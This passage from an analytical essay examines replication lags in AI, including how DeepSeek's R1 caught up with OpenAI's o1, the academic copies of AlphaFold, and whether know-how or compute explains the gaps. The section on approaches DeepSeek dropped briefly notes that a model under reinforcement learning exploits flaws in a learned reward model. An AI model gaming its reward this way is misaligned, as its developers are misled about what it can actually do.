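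These stages did little for competition mathematics. On AIME 2024, the first intermediate version scored 59.0%, well below R1-Zero, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so R1's AIME 2024 score was not just the result of having seen the questions.

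### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

DeepSeek also tried the two approaches that outsiders favoured, and it published its reasons for dropping them.

DeepSeek ran into three problems with process reward models. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic grading may not be good enough and human grading is too slow to scale up. Finally, a model under RL learns to exploit the flaws in a trained reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is close to how OpenAI had described using its learned scoring function, but in large-scale RL their benefit did not justify the extra computation.

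DeepSeek's attempt at tree search also failed. A language model can continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can move, so the tree becomes unmanageable. DeepSeek capped the number of branches from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also depends on a value model, which estimates how promising each partial answer is. AlphaGo had improved by making its value model steadily better, but DeepSeek could not do the same with text. It did find that search guided by a good value model can improve the answers of a model that has already been trained.

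DeepSeek was one team working under its own conditions, and it says these failures do not mean the approaches cannot produce good reasoning models. The failures also do not show that OpenAI avoided these approaches. OpenAI has never published its method for o1, which may have used a process reward model.

DeepSeek reported a third negative result. It first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. The method clearly worked only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Qin and colleagues were using a 7-billion-parameter model, so they might have gained little from GRPO even if they had known exactly what to do. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because RL can apparently work on a small model that has already been trained on enough mathematics. DeepSeek also applied RL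 to a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard fine-tuned version of the same model.

### The other reasoning models

DeepSeek released a reasoning model before R1. On 20 November 2024, the company put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site and said that it performed at o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH. Users could read its reasoning but could not download the weights. About a week later, Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview. In DeepSeek's tests, QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, above the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 54.5%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

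Moonshot AI announced k0-math, a mathematics model, in mid-November, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December. Zeng and colleagues also list Skywork-o1 and InternThinker among the industrial models of that autumn. They left the Chinese companies' models out of their review because the developers had not published their techniques. Without those details, academic groups could see for most of this period that others were succeeding, but not how they were doing it.

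On 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, with a reported score of 77.5% on AIME 2024. Its technical report describes RL without tree search, a value model or a process reward model. Two companies had arrived at similar simplifications by the same date, so it is less likely that DeepSeek's success depended on something peculiar to its own set-up. They may still have learned from the same published research, or from each other's earlier models.

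### Which clock to use

R1's lag is usually given as 130 days, counted from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Other starting points are defensible and give very different lags. OpenAI did not release the full o1 until December, and the model's system card, a report on its safety testing, is dated 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). DeepSeek compared R1 with an even later version of o1, dated 17 December.

When OpenAI began work on o1 is much less certain. Willison (2024) mentions in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the project was rumoured to be codenamed Strawberry. News reports used that name in July 2024, and in November 2023 they described an earlier OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning called Q*. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published a starting date. The September post shows only that o1 existed some time before its announcement, because OpenAI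 had already trained a further model from it and entered that model in the programming olympiad.

| Start of the clock | Date | Time until R1 |
|---|---|---|
| First news reports of Q* | November 2023 | about 14 months |
| Announcement of o1, release of o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Release of the full o1 | 5 December 2024 | 46 days |
| Version of o1 that DeepSeek compared with R1 | 17 December 2024 | 34 days |

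The end of the clock can move too. If matching o1-preview on mathematics is enough, DeepSeek did so with R1-Lite-Preview after 69 days.

The replication lag should be measured from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which already included the full model's scores. The 46-day gap between the releases of the full o1 and R1 mostly reflects OpenAI's decision to hold back the full model for 84 days, so it doesn't measure the time DeepSeek needed. The gap does matter commercially, because it is how long OpenAI had the full o1 on the market before anyone could download a comparable model. By then OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, so R1 matched a model that was no longer OpenAI's best.

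The 14-month figure would be useful for comparing how long it takes to do something first with how long it takes to do it second, but this requires both companies' starting dates. If o1 took OpenAI more than a year and R1 took DeepSeek four months, the announcement of o1 saved DeepSeek a lot of work. DeepSeek's starting date is also unclear, because its account of the experiment on the small mathematics model can be read to mean that the work took place before o1 came out.

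### A simple method that few people chose

The core of R1-Zero can be described in a paragraph, and its main parts were public before o1. Other researchers had rewarded models for correct answers, and DeepSeek had published GRPO earlier in 2024. Yet none of the ten attempts in Zeng and colleagues' review combined plain sampling, a reward for the final answer alone, and an RL algorithm like PPO or GRPO. OpenReasoner came close, with sampling and PPO, but it rewarded individual steps.

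Outsiders therefore mostly lacked knowledge of which method to choose. They had several plausible ones and couldn't tell from OpenAI's post which would keep improving with more training. The ones they picked were reasonable, and had better theoretical arguments behind them than the one that worked. Few people had the know-how, but any of them could have passed it on in September with one sentence telling outsiders to drop the search and the step grading and reward only correct answers.

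That sentence would not have been enough to make R1, which also took a strong base model, a long series of later training stages, and software that could generate and score millions of long answers. It is also unclear how DeepSeek chose correctly. It tried small models, process rewards and tree search, and moved on from each. It may have had the judgement to do that after a few small experiments, or enough chips to run everything. DeepSeek published the cost of the runs that worked but not of the ones that failed, so we can't tell which from R1 alone.

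## The view that published ideas and a demonstration are enough

In the autumn of 2024, one sentence of advice would have kept most of the groups trying to copy o1 from pursuing the wrong methods. Some people think that frontier know-how can nearly always be stated this briefly. They believe that most of the ideas behind an advance are public before anyone makes it, and that a competent group can work out the rest once someone has shown that the result is possible. If they are right, outsiders, including some small groups, should regularly match results without the original team's help.

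### The "no moat" memo

The best-known statement of this view is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Somebody shared the memo on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they said they disagreed with it.

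Sernau wrote, "We have no secret sauce." Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. Research on language models had also become so cheap that institutions worldwide could build on each other's work and try more things than Google could.

Sernau relied mainly on what happened after the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, leaked in March 2023. Within two weeks, outsiders had trained it to follow instructions, in a few hours on a single consumer graphics card. They used a published technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 2 × 4,096 × 8, or 65,536. By early April, a group at Berkeley had trained a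 chatbot called Koala for $100, and more than half the time people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference.

Most of these projects started from LLaMA's weights, and some also trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so they show only that outsiders could cheaply adapt a finished model. A better example from Sernau's timeline is the chip company Cerebras, which trained models from scratch using GPT-3's architecture. It followed published rules for balancing model size against data and for carrying settings over from small models to large ones. Its models clearly beat earlier copies of GPT-3, but GPT-3 was almost three years old by then.

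Sernau predicted that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" those of Google and OpenAI. More than three years later, open models are still several months behind on most measures. He also thought giant models were slowing Google down, and that many cheap improvements to small models would win. Yet the open models that have come closest to the frontier are huge. DeepSeek-V3 has about fifty times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter models he admired.

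Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, wrote in *We Have No Moat* (2025), soon after R1's release, that the closed labs' head start had shrunk to 24 hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open language models, is more cautious. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up", although he finds them "far closer than many would've expected". This weaker version of the argument, in which know-how spreads too fast for anyone to get years ahead but too slowly to erase a lead of months, fits the measured lags much better than Zemlin's.

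### What a demonstration gives away

A lab always has more plausible ideas than it can afford to try at full scale. Knowing that a rival has succeeded changes which ones are worth funding, even if the rival explains nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab thinks an approach has a 10% chance of being sound. The details are hard to get right, so even if it is sound, each attempt has only a one-in-three chance of working. The first attempt then has about a 3% chance of success. If three attempts fail, the probability that the approach is sound drops to

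0.10 × (2/3)³ / (0.10 × (2/3)³ + 0.90) ≈ 3%

and a fourth attempt has only a 1% chance. Most managers would have stopped by then. But if a rival has already made the approach work, the first attempt has a 33% chance, and so does the fourth, provided that the attempts are independent. The lab now knows that it failed because it got the details wrong, so it makes sense to keep looking for the mistake.

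A demonstration usually proves that a result is possible without showing which approach produced it. After o1's release, for example, many outsiders still pursued tree search or grading each reasoning step. A demonstration helps outsiders most when the announcement also rules out most of the alternatives.

The effect may also work faster than public dates suggest. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If it is true, at least one well-placed rival needed little more than the news, and the quickest follower took less time than the 130 days between o1 and R1.

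### AlphaFold 2 from an outline

Protein folding is a cleaner test than o1, because the followers started from a short public outline and finished before the full method was published. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which biologists had tried for decades to predict from the chain. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far better than any other entry at CASP14, a competition to predict protein structures that the organisers have not yet made public. DeepMind only outlined the method at the CASP14 conference.

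Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five things they learned from it:

- The network started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, where earlier methods had used statistics computed from them.
- It used attention, which can relate distant parts of the chain, in place of convolution, which works mainly on neighbours.
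- It had one track for the sequence and another for a map of distances between amino acids, and passed information back and forth between them.
- A further network refined the positions of the atoms directly, in a way that did not depend on how the protein was turned in space.
- Training adjusted all of these parts together, working back from the final coordinates.

They did not know AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, or the error measures and training tricks DeepMind had used, so they tried many ways of connecting the parts. A two-track network did considerably better than their previous method. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 did not have, raised accuracy again. Their graphics cards had too little memory to train on large proteins, so they trained on pieces totalling 260 amino acids.

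The resulting model, RoseTTAFold, was making predictions in a continuous public test by 15 May 2021, less than six months after the competition. It came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Reading from a published chart, Epoch AI puts average scores on CASP14 proteins at about 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the true one. It estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2. Missing know-how may explain some of the ten-point gap, but Baek and colleagues also suggest that their hardware limited the size of their models, and that DeepMind may have used more computing for each prediction. DeepMind reported using several GPUs for days on a single protein, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU after a database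 search of an hour and a half.

Published text was enough, or nearly enough, for the academic project OpenFold to rebuild the unreleased parts of AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had released the model's weights and described its architecture, but kept back the training code and some of the data. OpenFold largely succeeded in rebuilding these with its first training run, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who co-founded OpenFold, attributes this to how well DeepMind had engineered the original. A method that tolerates small mistakes is easier to copy from a description, so a good description may not be enough to reproduce a method that is more sensitive to errors.

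### Reimplementing AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as drugs and DNA. DeepMind published a detailed description but at first withheld the model's weights, and it has never allowed commercial use of them. Drug companies therefore had a strong reason to want a copy, and several groups tried to make one.

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after AlphaFold 3 |
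|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 |
| Boltz-2 | Boltz team | June 2025 | 13 |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold | October 2025 | 17 |

Boltz-1 is the best evidence that a small group can reproduce a frontier model from published ideas. Two graduate students led the work, which took four months, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, explain that they first reproduced the architecture from DeepMind's supplementary material and then improved parts of it, such as by reordering the operations in one module so that information reached the next step sooner. They trained for 68,000 steps with 128 examples each. AlphaFold 3 used about four times as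 much computing, training for nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples each. Some of Boltz-1's training data came from OpenFold, an earlier copy, so the group needed fewer resources.

In the Boltz-1 developers' own tests, on 541 recent structures and 66 from a later CASP competition, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 performed about equally. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate on average, probably because DeepMind used extra training data for RNA and DNA.

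The gap is larger on harder tests. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* covers antibodies and T-cell receptors, two kinds of immune protein, bound to their targets. AlphaFold 3 generally beat both copies on these structures. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* reports that Boltz-2 improved on Boltz-1 but was still slightly behind AlphaFold 3.

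Open models passed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies only in 2026. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that on one set of antibody complexes the best of them, OpenDDE, had a success rate of 76.1%, against a published 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. On a stricter set, designed to exclude structures the models could have trained on, the lead was smaller, at 68.2% to 60.9%, and one of the new models, Protenix-v2, scored below AlphaFold 3. Tamarind offers these models to its customers, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the replication lag for AlphaFold 3 seems to be about six months on typical structures and about two years on antibodies.

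People who worked on the copies blame part of the delay on missing details. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, describes tricks that are in the creators' heads but not in the code or the supplement. Some are technical settings, which DeepMind could have written down. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of the two students behind Boltz-1, had trouble with the public database of protein structures, which is full of ambiguities. He told MIT News that working with it takes "pure domain knowledge that one just has to acquire". But he and his colleagues acquired enough to build Boltz-1 in four months.

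Cost also caused some of the delay. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, and OpenFold had to generate its own. According to Understanding AI, the project has used about $17 million of donated computing, and the dataset alone cost about $15 million.

### Deep Research in a day

Zemlin's figure of 24 hours comes from a different kind of product. In early February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a system that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. It consists of a language model and a framework, the software that lets the model use tools and organises its work into steps. OpenAI said little about the framework, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave itself a day to build one.

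Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes the copy, which used a simple text-only web browser and a file reader from a Microsoft project. The team's main change was to have the model write its actions as short programs, which can combine several steps and store results for later. The copy scored 55.15% on GAIA, a set of questions that require looking things up and combining the answers. With the same setup but actions written in JSON, a standard data format, it scored 33%.

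Deep Research had scored 67.36%, and the best earlier open framework about 46%, so the team closed a little under half the gap in a day. They attributed part of the remaining gap to OpenAI's better web browser. The copy ran on o1, as Hugging Face said when announcing it, so it still depended on OpenAI for the language model, by far the hardest part to make. At least five other open versions appeared at about the same time.

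This is good evidence that outsiders can quickly work out the software around a model, but very limited evidence about training one. Alibaba later trained an open model specifically for this work, Tongyi DeepResearch, which matched or beat proprietary agents on several tests, according to IBM's *Deep research on a dime*.

### How fast know-how leaks in other industries

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study of the cost and time needed to imitate 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original development and took 70% as long. These figures varied widely, and for about half of the products the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%.

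Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by about 11%, and by 30% for prescription drugs.

For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. Mansfield found that this was often because the innovator had better know-how, by which he meant technical information from long experience with related products. This information was not in patents, and rivals could not easily get it, at least for a while.

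In a later survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year. Leading AI developers have often matched a rival's result in less time than these firms took to learn the details.

That comparison makes AI know-how look easier to obtain than it may be. Mansfield's imitation times include building pilot plants and starting up manufacturing, while an AI developer can reuse the same chips for one model after another. His ratios also start when the imitator begins work, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows when that was for R1. His cost results are more useful. Imitators in ordinary industries saved only about a third of the cost on average, even with the product in front of them. If AI is similar, a demonstration makes the work cheaper, but the imitator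 still has to do most of it.

### Labs that publish less

Public ideas help only groups with the skill to use them, and the successful followers here were already experienced. The RoseTTAFold team, for example, had come second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. A more serious problem for this view is that the supply of public ideas may be shrinking.

DeepMind's protein models show the change. Outsiders were soon able to use AlphaFold 2 freely. For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind published the method but restricted the weights, because its parent company Alphabet wanted to use the model for commercial drug discovery. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter criticising *Nature* for publishing the paper without more detail. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that had developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, announced a successor called IsoDDE. The company's 27-page report presents results but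 gives little idea of how to achieve them, according to Scientific American.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that IsoDDE is more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Tamarind compared the new open models only with AlphaFold 3, so its results don't show whether those models have caught up with IsoDDE. Companies that copy a published model may also keep their later work secret. Chai Discovery, which released the first copy in the table above, has kept its next model, Chai-2, proprietary, according to a report carried by Patsnap.

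Publication does seem to help ideas spread faster. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimates from citations that scientific findings took 3.3 years to pass from one American firm to another, while technology took 4.8 years between the same firms.

Training data for language models is also becoming harder to get. Lambert points out that programmers have put huge amounts of code online, but that the leading labs are now moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where much more of the material is private. They pay very large sums for new practice environments in which a model can learn such tasks by trial and error. Follower labs, many of them Chinese, can often buy the same environments later at a steep discount. This helps them keep up, but it doesn't teach them how to make the environments themselves.

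Defenders of the view can reply that the leading lab's silence matters little as long as one capable follower publishes. If five labs work out a secret method and each independently has a 30% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. OpenAI never explained how it trained o1, but within months DeepSeek published how it had trained R1. DeepSeek has also published other methods, such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process a long text. Openness can also spread from one lab to another, as when Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models by releasing ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

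This reply convincingly explains how the third and fourth groups match a result, since they can start from the first follower's paper. It doesn't explain how the first follower managed without one. It also depends on companies' decisions to publish, which they can reverse. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta has wavered on releasing its newest ones. Even companies that publish a lot leave things out. DeepSeek didn't release R1's training data or code, so Hugging Face started a project to recreate them.

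If published methods were enough, followers should also need few experiments of their own. Epoch AI takes the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI as a sign that followers still have to find out what works, even when they copy, although some of those experiments may be attempts at something new. Epoch AI also doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

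## The view that compute is what counts

Two labs can know the same things and still finish months apart because one has ten times as many chips. If this is the usual reason for a lag, followers mostly know what to do and are waiting for enough compute to run the experiments and train the model. People who hold this view accept that ideas and skill are necessary, but think enough groups have both for compute to decide who is ahead.

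### What it cost to copy GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best-documented early case. DeepMind surpassed it after 7 months, and Meta matched it with OPT-175B after 23. Ben Cottier, who studied nine large language models of that period for Rethink Priorities, concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to making a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Data cost much less, and most of the necessary ideas became public.

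| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough, and the total cost of GPT-3 could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Still, Meta probably paid far less than OpenAI. Part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which were up to six times as efficient, and part from better public software and published advice. A group that can't afford to replicate a model in the first year may be able to afford it in the second without becoming more skilled.

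Cottier also estimates that a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. The estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting skilled people, so it doesn't show that they were easy to find.

Spending more on compute could replace some of the skill needed for replication. With about $2 million for compute, a group would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failed runs, so about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion parameters would have been enough. But compute doesn't explain DeepMind's seven-month lag, since DeepMind already had the chips.

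### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni tried to measure how much compute matters in general, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. The terms on the right separate four influences:

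- β is the effect of scale, meaning how much the log-odds rise when compute grows tenfold.
- δ is the same for all models released in one of three periods. It captures progress that the whole field shares, such as better published methods.
- ν is the same for all models from one developer. It captures whatever makes that developer's models consistently better or worse than their compute and date would predict.
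- ε is what remains for the individual model, which might be a specialisation, a lucky run, or a technique the developer had only just found.

The estimate of β is 0.79. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so its log-odds are 0. Ten times the compute raises its log-odds to 0.79, or odds of about 2.2 to 1, which is a score of about 69%. The same tenfold increase raises a score of 90% to only about 95%.

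Dividing any other effect by β converts it into compute. The last period's effect, for example, is 0.69 higher than the first's, so developers in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same score. The largest developer effects, for Microsoft and Nvidia, are equivalent to about 61 times the compute of a typical small developer, while DeepSeek's is equivalent to only 2.3 times. Among models from a single developer, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

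Compute at the frontier grew by much more than any of these factors. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, scored 84.6% with roughly 5,000 times the compute.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
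| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

On this view, more compute would have been enough to produce the whole improvement in AI performance. Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni calculate that scale accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and they conclude that a developer without superior access to compute is unlikely to stay in the lead.

But a follower only has to reach a score that somebody else has already reached, and the same study finds that efficiency matters much more for this than for advancing the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the drop. Although 15% is far below the frontier, this result is closer to what a replication lag measures than the 88% is.

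### Weak points in the regression

Compute explains 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and 47% remains unexplained. Some of the unexplained part may be know-how, because a fixed developer effect doesn't capture discoveries made partway through the period, which improve only a company's later models. The developer effect also includes help from stronger models as well as know-how. Microsoft, for example, trained a later model, Phi-4-reasoning, on data from OpenAI's o3-mini.

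The estimates are weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most here. The data include few of their models, so their effects are not statistically distinguishable from that of a small developer. These companies also publish little about training, so the study relies on a website's guesses at the size of their models and datasets. Those guesses imply that GPT-4.5 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's later Grok 4.

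The choice of the first frontier model matters too. OpenAI released GPT-4 four months before Meta released Llama 2 70B, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 26 times as much compute. Measured from GPT-4, frontier compute grew by a factor of about 190, which is still large but far less than 5,000.

Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni repeated the analysis without the website's guesses, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. They still found that scale contributed most, but they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure is consistent with counting all of V3's parameters, including those not active on a given token. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times Llama 2 70B's compute. With β unchanged, scale would then supply about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds between the two models, rather than the study's 1.5. This is only a rough check,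 because correcting every model of this type would also change β, but it suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency mattered much more than the published figures imply.

The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't cover the compute a model uses while generating an answer. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, although scale remains the largest factor. On a second test, of competition mathematics, the share due to scale at the frontier fell slightly over the period, from 75% to 73%. The regression is good evidence that compute drove most of the improvement in ordinary language models up to early 2025, but much weaker evidence about how R1 caught up with o1.

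### Why a tenfold gap is hard to close

Epoch AI argues for this view differently, by asking how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could catch up. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, more than ten times what MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent on compute for research and development over a similar period. To close the gap, the poorer labs need something that helps them more than it helps Anthropic, because if every lab became twice as efficient, the gap would still be tenfold.

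One option is to invent better methods. A shortage of chips can encourage this, because a lab with a small budget has more reason to try a risky idea that might save a lot of compute. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention method and GRPO show that such labs can do original work. But richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

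Some methods also work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high level of prediction error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A lab with more chips gains more from such a method. However, most of the later improvements to the Transformer that they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. Their largest model also had only 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations.

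Inventing a method can take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the inventors of the Transformer needed only one machine with eight older chips. But Barnett counts only the experiments that the papers report, which leaves out failures and many of the larger tests that showed an idea still worked in a big model. The compute used to develop an innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

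The second option is to copy. Epoch AI's main objection is that rich labs can copy too. They can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can guess at their methods, and researchers move in both directions. Economists have found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could offset a tenfold disadvantage, although market value isn't a measure of compute efficiency.

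The third is distillation, which Epoch AI thinks helps the poorer labs most, though probably not by a full factor of ten. Overall, it concludes that they probably can't make up the whole gap, with a possible exception for big breakthroughs such as reasoning models.

### What the experiments buy

The final training run is a small part of what a lab spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

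| Company | Compute for research and development, one year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI therefore had about $4.5 billion for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released, and MiniMax had about $110 million. On the compute view, this gap matters most, because the lab with 40 times the budget can test many more ideas.

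But the same numbers can support the opposite view. If 90% of the cost goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer can avoid most of that cost. Followers should then spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax appears to, but Z.ai hardly does. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though that is probably an underestimate. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

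Experiments also turn compute into knowledge. A lab may spend a billion dollars learning which of its ideas work in a large model, but the results may fit on a page, and a rival that obtains them doesn't have to spend the same amount. The compute view is therefore strongest where a follower has to repeat the experiments, either because it doesn't have the results or because they don't carry over to its own models and chips. Where the results leak, the remaining compute barrier is the cost of the final run, which several companies have been able to afford.

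### R1 on a tenth of the compute

R1 is the hardest case for this view to explain. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at a speculative 4 × 10²⁵, yet the two performed about equally well. DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six.

The figure for R1 is fairly solid. Most of it is V3's pretraining, which follows from the published numbers of parameters and tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* estimated the main RL stage by multiplying the training steps, questions per step, answers per question, tokens per answer, active parameters, and operations per parameter and token:

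8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI had to take its figures of 1,024 questions and 64 answers from an earlier DeepSeek paper. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used 32 and 16, so the whole run involved about 1% as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed. Even if those answers were several times longer than assumed, the RL stage probably took less than 10²³ FLOP, or under 3% of the compute used to pretrain V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost $294,000, not counting the base model.

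The o1 figure is much less certain. It is based on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's compute and on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. Neither total includes the compute used for experiments, so the gap in total development compute could be larger or smaller than a factor of ten.

Defenders of the compute view reply that R1 came just after a new method had let everybody make a large, one-time improvement with little extra compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the size of that improvement. It fits a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then uses the curve to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates from other tests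 and models range from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. Part of this gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

In a January 2025 essay quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was at a "crossover point". Reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning was so new that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Companies that could spend hundreds of millions had not yet done so, so for a few months the richest labs were not using their main advantage in the part of training that mattered most.

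This is a good explanation of why R1 did so much better than GPT-4o. It doesn't fully explain why R1 tied with o1, because o1 had the same one-time gain on top of a base model that had probably taken far more compute. The reply also depends on the claim that the extra pretraining made little difference on the tests where the two models tied. There is some support for this claim, since R1 and o1 were level on mathematics, which RL improves greatly, while o1 was well ahead on factual recall.

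DeepSeek's own efficiency must also have helped. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and performs significantly worse, which Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek's better algorithms. Epoch AI also says that having a good, cheap base model is most of the difficulty in making RL work. This part of R1's success looks like know-how, which DeepSeek had built up during 2024.
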